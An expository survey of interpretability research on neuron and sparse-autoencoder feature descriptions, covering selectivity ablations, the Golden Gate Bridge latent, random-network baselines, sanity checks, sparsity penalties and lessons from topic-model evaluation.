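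Patching had much larger effects when the researchers instead chose neurons whose activations closely followed the concept in the test sentences, so the failure was not due to an insensitive test. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer. That is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. The descriptions may therefore have failed partly because single neurons are the wrong thing to describe.

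### Units that respond to one class

Even an accurate name does not show that the network needs the unit. Image classifiers allow a cleaner test of this, because the classes supply ready-made concepts and nobody has to write a description. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

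Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on photographs of cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

The researchers ablated units one at a time by setting their activations to zero, and recorded how much worse the network did on test images. If the selective units mattered most, removing them should have done the most damage. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a network trained on ImageNet,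 removing selective units was again no more harmful than removing the others.

Ablating single units can understate their importance. If several units do the same job, removing one changes little, just as backup attention heads can make up for the loss of the head they replace. Measuring only overall accuracy can also miss an effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite a finding by Zhou and colleagues that removing a selective unit lowers accuracy on some classes but raises it on others, which offsets the loss. The classes that lost accuracy were not always the ones the unit responded to most strongly.

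Leavitt and Morcos avoided these problems by changing how much selectivity a network learned in the first place. They trained networks to minimise

classification loss − α × average selectivity

so that a negative α discouraged selectivity and a positive α encouraged it. In ResNet-18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, they lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. When they lowered selectivity further, to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without any intervention. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could divide selectivity by 20 and lose only about 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity did much more harm, and at the strongest setting ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

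A network might have met this demand by moving its selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. The researchers therefore searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these also became less selective in most layers, though not in the last two convolutional layers.

These experiments show that an image classifier can do well with few class-selective units, but a network that has such units may still use them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters in the first epochs, or passes through the training data. Neither study tested units that respond to simpler properties, such as textures, or units in language models. Still, Leavitt and Morcos had good reason to warn later that class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring, because it is easy to see and describe but turned out to be a poor guide to which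 units matter.

### The "Golden Gate Bridge feature"

SAEs are meant to separate the concepts that neurons mix, so the names given to latents might seem more accurate than those given to neurons. The most famous example is from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and called one latent the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. Its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. In several languages, it was also the most active latent on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge.

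To check whether the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fit the feature at every activation strength, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations from 0, for text unrelated to the bridge, to 3, for text that the name fits cleanly. Ratings were high for strong activations and fell as activations weakened. Some weak activations came from text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers suggest that activation strength may reflect how confident the model under study is that the concept is present, or how central an example the text is. They also suggest that the SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or that the name may be slightly wrong.

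*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, objects to the latent's name. The critic estimates that the name fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations, and says that by Anthropic's own ratings the typical activation is irrelevant to the bridge. The critic compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". The estimate is rough because the critic read it off a graph by eye, but Anthropic also reports that the name fits less well as activations weaken.

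The critic's practical worry is about monitoring. Suppose a developer wants to shut a model down whenever a latent for some dangerous concept becomes active. If that latent behaved like the invented suspension-bridge latent, 850 of every 1,000 alarms would be false. If the developer raised the threshold to half the latent's maximum activation, only 10 of every 100 alarms would be false, but the monitor would miss 110 of the 200 real cases.

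Templeton and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They add that very weak activations probably mean little, since rounding them down to zero barely worsens the SAE's reconstruction. One commenter on the critique proposes weighting each activation by its strength instead of counting them all equally. If each band's strength is taken to be its midpoint, this raises the share of the invented latent's activations that fits its name from 15% to 34%. The commenter also points out that small activations still matter, because removing them makes the model's predictions somewhat worse.

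The best evidence for the name comes from steering, in which researchers set a latent's activation themselves. When Templeton and colleagues fixed this one at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a steered version that the company then let the public talk to. What weak activations mean hardly matters to someone steering a model, because they choose the strength. But an experiment at ten times the maximum is weak evidence of what an activation at a tenth of the maximum means. The name seems to be a fair description of what the latent does when researchers turn it up, but a misleading one of what is in the text whenever the latent is active.

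Whether strong activations really do most of the work in normal use is a separate matter, and the evidence from neurons is against it. Oikarinen and Weng ablated each neuron in ResNet-50 and measured how much of its total effect came from the images that activated it most:

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
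| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2% has about seven times the effect of an average image, but these images are so few that nearly all the effect comes from other images. SAE latents may well behave differently, because each one is inactive on most inputs. A latent's effect must then come from the few inputs that activate it, though not necessarily from those that activate it most strongly.

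### Text that should activate a latent but does not

The Golden Gate dispute was about precision. Recall is harder to measure because researchers need examples of text that should activate the latent. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that a "flower" latent may activate on a description of one flower but not another, and that such cases are common.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured the problem on a large scale in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity was the share of the new passages that activated it. This method doesn't rely on a written description, which might be wrong even if the latent is consistent.

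Most of the latents the researchers tested in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, did well. But of 1,347 latents with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were not the problem, the researchers asked judges to assess a mixture of passages without telling them where each came from. The judges called 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% for passages that did activate it.

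Only about 6% of the highly rated latents were this unreliable, but the true figure could be higher because Tian and colleagues left out latents that were rare or that stopped responding when the examples were shortened. This filter removed about four fifths of the latents in the largest SAEs, and they say it may favour simpler latents. Larger SAEs also had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is that a general latent can fail to activate when a more specific one is active, as when an algebra latent is active and a mathematics latent is not.

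Some researchers propose giving a neuron more than one label. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) assigns each concept to a range of the neuron's activations, centred on its average response to that concept, so one neuron can have several labels at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet, and fit the weights to its whole range of activations. Either approach could label the ResNet-50 neuron with both snow and dogs.

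A name can also fit the activations well but describe the wrong property. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a latent may seem to represent reasoning when it only responds to words such as "wait", which are common when models reason at length. Steering can't rule this out, because turning up the latent can make the model write "wait" more often, which may make the text that follows look more reflective. The paper recommends paraphrasing the top examples. The name is wrong if the latent stops activating when a paraphrase keeps the reasoning but removes "wait".

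## Readable features found in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores were often similar for trained and random networks. This is partly because of how researchers train SAEs and score descriptions.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, into a much longer list z of latent activations. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

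z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are grids of weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

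The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latent activations to zero, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly by activating the first two latents at 3 and 4, or by activating only the third at 5. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favours the second. Researchers hope that the sparsest description will also match the network's own concepts, but the formula contains no term for meaning or for what the rest of the network does with x.

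Many newer SAEs limit the number of active latents in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A common measure of how well any SAE rebuilds the activations is

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0.

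### Scoring a description

Heap and colleagues used a version of the auto-interpretability score from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025). For each latent, Paulo and colleagues gave a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and had it write a description of the latent.

A second language model, the scoring model, can then test the description in several ways. In "detection", it predicts whether each passage activates the latent. In "fuzzing", some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model predicts whether the marks are in the right place. For a latent described as "words for going back", a mark on "retreat" in "were forced to retreat" would be right, and one on "forced" would be wrong. Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing. Their score is the probability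 that the scoring model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

Of the automatic scores that Paulo and colleagues compared, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of how well descriptions fitted the text, with a rank correlation of 0.69. That agreement makes it a practical substitute for a human reader but a poor independent check on one. Paulo and colleagues warn that a description can score well on fuzzing by naming the right token, even if it misses the context in which the token activates the latent.

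### Similar scores from trained and random networks

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate SAEs on five versions of each model. The versions differ in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input, and in their other weights:

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
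|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Random, as saved before training | Random, as saved before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Noise control | A new random list every time a token appears | Trained |

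For each SAE, a language model described and scored 100 randomly chosen latents. In the largest Pythia model, the auto-interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random networks, and often far lower for the control. In the smallest models, the random networks' auto-interpretability scores were relatively low.

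The noise control kept the trained weights but gave a word like "papers" a different embedding each time it appeared, and its latents were close to unreadable. The fully random networks had no trained weights, but each token kept the same embedding, and their latents were readable. So a good score seems to require the network to represent each word consistently, but not to have learned anything.

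The auto-interpretability score also failed to detect a poor SAE. For Pythia-1B, the researchers trained an SAE with a far smaller dictionary and only four latents active at a time. It explained clearly less variance, but its scores were similar.

### Latents that follow a single word

Heap and colleagues published examples of readable latents from random networks. One was most active on "trainers", in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Another was most active on "papers", whether these were sandpaper, essays or vehicle documents. A third responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A reader and a scoring model could easily agree about the "papers" latent, even though its network had never been trained.

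Trained networks have such latents too, including one in the first layer of Pythia-6.9B that responded mainly to "security". To measure how closely a latent follows particular words, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activations over tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1.

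In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. Latents with higher entropy, which respond to more different tokens, generally had worse descriptions in the random networks, but some in the trained networks still had accurate ones. These are the best candidates for something learned, though they don't show up in an average score. High entropy alone does not show that a latent reflects something learned, since the noise control had high entropy throughout.

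Several readers had expected a result like this. In a forum thread about it, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argues that single-token latents explain the similar scores, because "activates on this token" is the easiest description to test. The thread also quotes a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, which found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature", and others that activated on seemingly arbitrary pieces of LaTeX or code. The researchers could tell the random network from the trained one by looking beyond the single-token latents. They could not find sensible interpretations for the others and concluded that training had created a richer structure.

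Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to a narrower claim about metrics. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in untrained ones.

### What random weights preserve

The latents for single words are not hallucinations. Language is sparse, in that any one passage uses only a few of the many available words and concepts, and a random network can preserve this. Suppose an input x combines a few features, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

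Wx = (WD)z

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD, but the same few entries of z are active. An SAE can therefore recover much the same features after the layer as before it.

Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word embeddings through small random networks with ReLUs. SAEs could describe the outputs of these networks at least as sparsely as the inputs, which suggests that random networks may add sparse structure. This was true for the artificial data even when the input was Gaussian noise. The researchers did not determine whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in random transformers.

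On this view, the SAE is faithful to the random network, which does perform a simple computation on its input. This limits what the null model can show. Even if a trained network and a random one both have a latent for "papers", the trained network may use its latent for something the random network cannot do.

### Measures that separate the two networks

Other measures can tell trained and random networks apart. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, trained two sets of SAEs on Pythia-1B, one on the trained model and one on the model before training. They compared them on several tests:

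- Sparse probing looks for the latent that best distinguishes texts with some property, such as a biography of a nurse, and measures how well a simple classifier can identify the property from that latent alone. The SAEs from the trained model did much better.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, for example because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Researchers ablate the latents related to gender and see whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions. The SAEs from the trained model again did much better.
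- Auto-interpretability, scored by detection, was only slightly higher for the trained model.
- Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents for one property and checks that this harms the classifier for that property but not the others. Here the random model's SAEs scored higher.

Karvonen and colleagues caution that they designed these tests to compare SAEs on the same model. A classifier with access to the whole activation reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the random one, so the trained network's SAEs had more information available to them. Comparing SAEs with raw activations within the random network avoids this problem. The SAEs there did about as well as the raw activations or worse, so they had not isolated the properties in single latents, even if those latents were readable.

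The 84% means that a network with random weights preserves a good deal of information about a text's topic or language. Random networks may preserve less information of this kind about board games. Heap and colleagues cite a chess experiment in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare the way most words are.

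A method that doesn't use SAEs separated trained networks from random ones more sharply. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaning in the individual numbers that make up an activation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the average score was between 0.76 and 0.84 in three trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 in their random counterparts. Of 175 candidate features, none reached the threshold for discovery in two of the random models, and 11 reached it in the third, Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similar embeddings that pass through the random weights, which fits Heap and colleagues' explanation.

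The most direct follow-up is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), which measures whether a latent reappears when researchers retrain the SAE. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only their random starting weights. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a similar direction, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

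Gerasimov and colleagues then did the same with a random GPT-2, a test they call a "dead-salmon baseline" after a study that found apparent brain activity in a dead fish. Latents could still earn high detection scores, but few now reappeared consistently across runs. Even if the latents respond to single words, which are the same in every run, different runs may have settled on different ones, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 latents.

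Within the trained GPT-2, ablating stable latents also damaged the model's predictions much more than ablating four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy, so a careful reader might also learn which descriptions to distrust.

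An unstable latent can still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs lay in much the same region of the activations, even though their individual directions differed. The SAEs seem to have found the same structure and divided it up differently. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. The original design, which uses a sparsity penalty, produced more stable latents but worse reconstructions. Stability is therefore better evidence than readability that a latent reflects something real, but instability is only weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

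### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A null model can also replace part of the SAE and leave the network unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after testing SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

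When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different combinations come close to the same activation, just as two combinations could rebuild (3, 4), so a good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right combination.

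Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that they prevented from learning fully:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training, but its encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
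- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights, so training can change a latent's activation threshold and its decoder direction but not the direction the latent responds to.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
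| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test copies selected latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's output for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its output for the language as French.

The paper reports that the frozen versions matched trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These scores come from different versions. The frozen decoder did well on probing but badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Over a wider set of comparisons, the fully trained SAE had a statistically significant lead in explained variance in all 30 cases, in probing in 21 and in editing in 20. It is therefore fairer to say that the frozen versions nearly matched trained SAEs, though the gaps are still much smaller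 than one would expect if the metrics measured whether an SAE had learned the right features.

The soft-frozen version's high auto-interpretability score is also less surprising than it first seems, because the score depends on when a latent activates. The encoder determines that, and this version's encoder is fully trained. The frozen encoder is the stricter test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Even so, some results from the frozen versions look impressive. Korznikov and colleagues read the examples for the highest-scoring latents and found themes such as future deadlines and people's kindness. Bolukbasi and colleagues had similarly found readable patterns along random directions in BERT.

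Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent in the soft-frozen decoder can align exactly with a given true feature is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰. But a latent that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That could be enough to represent the feature roughly. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 lowers this maximum to about 0.31. Under that stricter limit, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Partial alignment therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the result.

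Some of the metrics may leave little room for training to improve the score. On sparse probing, guessing scores 0.50, and Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 on the same layer of Gemma by probing the raw activations without an SAE. With more than 73,000 latents to choose from, even a random dictionary is likely to contain some that correlate with a given concept by chance. On causal editing, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 at a later layer of the same model, so the test could not have shown a large advantage for training.

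This weakness also affects one of the paper's own conclusions. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real activations, because frozen versions of the TopK SAE scored close to the trained one there. But if the metrics can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, similar scores can't show that the trained SAE missed them. They are more careful about SAEs in general, and describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment of the method itself.

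A score based on what a latent does may be more sensitive to whether the SAE was trained. Paulo and colleagues increased the activation of latents in Gemma 2 9B, had the model write text, and measured how much that text raised the probability of each latent's description. Descriptions of latents from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a random SAE, especially under strong interventions. Latents with high fuzzing scores tended to score slightly lower on this test, so choosing the most readable latents would not have found the ones whose effects were easiest to describe. However, the random SAE was an easier baseline to beat than the partly frozen ones, because none of its parts had been trained.

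## Better scores, less readable features

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by how accurately they reconstruct activations and how few latents they need. In February 2024, Anthropic reported in an informal research note that changing the sparsity penalty had improved its SAEs on both measures, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers looked at the new latents, they found them much harder to interpret. Olah and Jermyn cite this in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* as a case in which summary statistics misled their own team.

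### How the tanh penalty avoids shrinkage

The usual penalty, called L1, adds up the latents' activations. Its known fault is shrinkage: training can reduce the penalty by making activations smaller, even for latents that the reconstruction needs. Suppose a latent must have an activation f of 3 for a perfect reconstruction. If the penalty has a weight of 1, training minimises

(3 − f)² + f

The minimum is at f = 2.5, so the SAE underestimates the activation by 0.5. Anthropic suspected that shrinkage partly explained why its SAEs reconstructed activations less well than it had hoped.

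The researchers replaced L1 with the penalty

(A/B) tanh(fB)

The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. A is therefore the slope of the penalty at zero, and A/B is the most that one latent can add to it. If A and B are both 1, the slope at f = 3 is only about 0.01, and training has almost no reason to shrink the activation. These are the best values of f under each penalty:

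| Activation needed for a perfect reconstruction | With L1 | With tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.995 |

Both penalties silence the weakest activation, because they have the same slope at zero. Only L1 takes much away from the strongest.

A penalty that levels off is also close to a simple count of the active latents, which training can't minimise directly because a count has no useful gradient. *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* discusses tanh as a smooth approximation to this count. Researchers use the same count to score sparsity, so training an SAE with tanh nearly optimises the score itself. Anthropic later raised the concern that several new types of SAE might have better sparsity scores only because their training optimises those scores more directly.

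### Why the scores missed the problem

The sparsity score, L0, is the average number of latents active on a token. The other score, loss recovered, shows how well the language model still predicts text when researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Suppose the model's prediction error is 3.0 normally, 4.0 without the layer and 3.1 with the reconstruction. Removing the layer adds 1.0 to the error, and using the reconstruction instead avoids 0.9 of that, so the loss recovered is 90%.

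Anthropic traced the latents' unreadability to how often they were active. The tanh SAEs had many more high-frequency latents than the L1 SAEs, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of inputs. A latent that is active that often is unlikely to represent something as specific as a bridge.

L0 can't reveal such latents because it depends only on the average frequency, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out. Here are two invented SAEs with 10,000 latents each:

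| | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on 20% of tokens | 0 | 100 |
| Latents active on 0.5% of tokens | 10,000 | 0 |
| Latents active on about 0.3% of tokens | 0 | 9,900 |
| L0 | 50 | 50 |

In the second SAE, the 100 frequent latents supply 20 of the 50 that are active on an average token. If nobody can interpret them, 40% of the latents active on a typical token are unreadable. Loss recovered doesn't measure this either, because it depends only on the reconstruction, which is the sum of all the latents' contributions, and not on how the SAE divides that sum among them.

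An average auto-interpretability score would hardly have helped. If the frequent latents score 0.2 and all the others 0.9, the second SAE's latents still average 0.89. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires, which here is 0.62.

Even human readers can miss the problem if they choose latents at random. In *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs of three types in a blinded study and found all three types similarly readable. Two of the types, JumpReLU and TopK, tended to have more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, and these were often less interpretable. But they made up fewer than 0.06% of the latents, so a random sample of 405 would most likely contain none. A reader who looks up which latents are active on an ordinary sentence would find them much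 sooner.

Comparing SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction can also favour the wrong one. *Sparse but Wrong (2025)* compared trained SAEs with a correct SAE, built from the known features of an artificial dataset. When both had to use fewer latents than the data required, the trained SAEs reconstructed the data more accurately because they mixed several features together in one latent.

### Whether the penalty was to blame

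Anthropic tried a wide range of values for A and B and several small changes to the SAE, but none fixed the problem. One theory was that L1 works partly because it penalises strong activations, so a latent that is often strongly active incurs a large penalty. In its simplest form, this theory implies that a large enough tanh penalty should also get rid of the frequent latents. It didn't, and the team put the approach aside.

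Two months later, Anthropic changed how it trained all its SAEs. Until then, it had fixed the length of every latent's decoder direction at 1. The researchers now let the lengths vary and multiplied each latent's activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. They also changed the SAEs' starting weights and raised the penalty gradually at the start of training.

In August 2024 Anthropic compared six SAE variants and reported that the problem with tanh had gone away. The tanh SAEs had about as many high-frequency latents as the other variants, and these latents were about as interpretable. The researchers' best guess was that their new training method had fixed the problem, but they didn't test which change was responsible.

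If they are right, the frequent latents in February probably appeared because training got stuck in poor solutions, not because the tanh penalty favoured them. Doubling the length of a latent's direction while halving its activation changes neither the reconstruction nor the new penalty. Any SAE trained the new way therefore has an exact equivalent with directions of length 1, which the old method could in principle have found with the same loss.

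The August comparison also scored the variants on interpretability, but those scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers had chosen the tests from a larger set because scores on them improved along with the loss on ordinary SAEs. That loss combines reconstruction and sparsity, the same two qualities that had misled the team in February. The direct comparison of high-frequency latents is more relevant.

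By January 2025, tanh was part of Anthropic's recommended method. The new SAEs use JumpReLU, and their sparsity penalty is

λ Σ tanh(4 fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖)

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of latent i's direction. This is the February penalty with B = 4, applied to the rescaled activations. The strength λ now rises from zero over the whole of training, and a further small penalty on silent latents keeps them from going permanently unused. The researchers say that they haven't tested all these choices separately.

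*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, an outside test, found these SAEs easy to train and better than BatchTopK on sparse probing when many latents were active. That is a fairly good sign, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable? (2026)* audited metrics, partly by checking them against artificial data with known features, and found one version of sparse probing the most reliable. But sparse probing doesn't measure whether a person can read the latents.

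The team therefore seems to have been right in February about the SAEs it inspected, but wrong about the penalty's prospects. It could tell from inspection that something had gone wrong, but not which part of the set-up had caused it.

### An earlier conflict over topic models

Researchers had faced a similar conflict 15 years earlier with topic models, which they used to study large collections of text. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic assigns a probability to every word. People name a topic after its most probable words, much as they name a latent after its top examples. Researchers often judged these models by predictive likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the words of documents it was not trained on.

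Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether models with better likelihood also had more meaningful topics. They trained three kinds of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Eight online workers did each of two tasks:

- In word intrusion, workers saw a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, which was improbable in that topic but probable in another. They had to pick the word that didn't belong. This is easy for "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but close to guesswork when a topic has no clear theme.
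- In topic intrusion, workers saw the title and opening sentences of a document with four topics. Three were the topics the model considered most prominent in the document, and the workers had to pick out the fourth.

The correlated topic model, which can represent topics that tend to appear together, generally predicted best. It had the best likelihood in three of the six settings, and in five it gave the highest average rank to the words that actually appeared. Yet people did worst on its topics in both tasks. Across all the models, workers tended to find fewer intruding words as likelihood improved. One topic from another model contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder.

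The word task may have been unfair to the correlated model. Chang and colleagues note that the intruder could come from a closely related topic, which would make it harder to spot even if the original topic made sense. The study also compared only nine models for each collection, too few to establish a precise trend. Still, the results show that likelihood was an unreliable guide to what people would find meaningful.

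Researchers then looked for an automatic score that did agree with people, and many settled on normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words a and b, it is

log[ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] / −log P(a, b)

where P(a) is the probability that a appears in a short stretch of text and P(a, b) is the probability that both words do. The score is 0 if the words appear together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always appear together. If each word appears in 1% of stretches and both appear in 0.5%, the score is 0.74. A topic's score combines those of all the pairs among its top words.

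In 2014 Lau and colleagues found that NPMI matched human judgements of the topic models then in use. Developers of later neural topic models kept using NPMI but stopped using human judges. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, surveyed 40 papers on neural topic models and found none that used human evaluation. They compared an older model with two neural ones, D-VAE and ETM, again on Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Each model produced 50 topics per collection. At least 15 workers judged each topic, because the researchers calculated that eight were too few to detect differences reliably. The workers did the word intrusion task or rated on a three-point scale how related a topic's words were.

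D-VAE clearly had the best NPMI scores. People did somewhat better on its topics in the intrusion task but rated the older model's topics higher. To measure how often the automatic scores were misleading, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. When the sets' NPMI scores differed significantly, people saw no meaningful difference in 31–48% of cases, depending on the task and text. The lowest such rate for any automatic score was 19%.

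NPMI had therefore matched human judgments on one family of models but was less reliable on another. Something similar seems to have happened with SAEs. Better sparsity may have been a fair sign of readable latents while everyone used L1, but it stopped being one when the penalty changed.

### What readers can miss

Human scores also depend on what people know. Workers knew the words in over 90% of cases for the older model and ETM, but only about 70% for D-VAE, whose topics included "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae". When Hoyle and colleagues left out answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, though NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models. Other topics used familiar words but made sense only to someone who knew the collection. One topic, from the newspaper's property listings, included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker",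 and only 23% of workers found its intruder.

High-frequency latents may be hard to read for a similar reason. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) that many of them reflect real properties of the network's activations. Some track a token's position in the text, while others follow parts of speech or raise the probability of words that begin with a certain letter. When the researchers removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, few high-frequency latents appeared. They should have come back if they were merely a by-product of SAE training.

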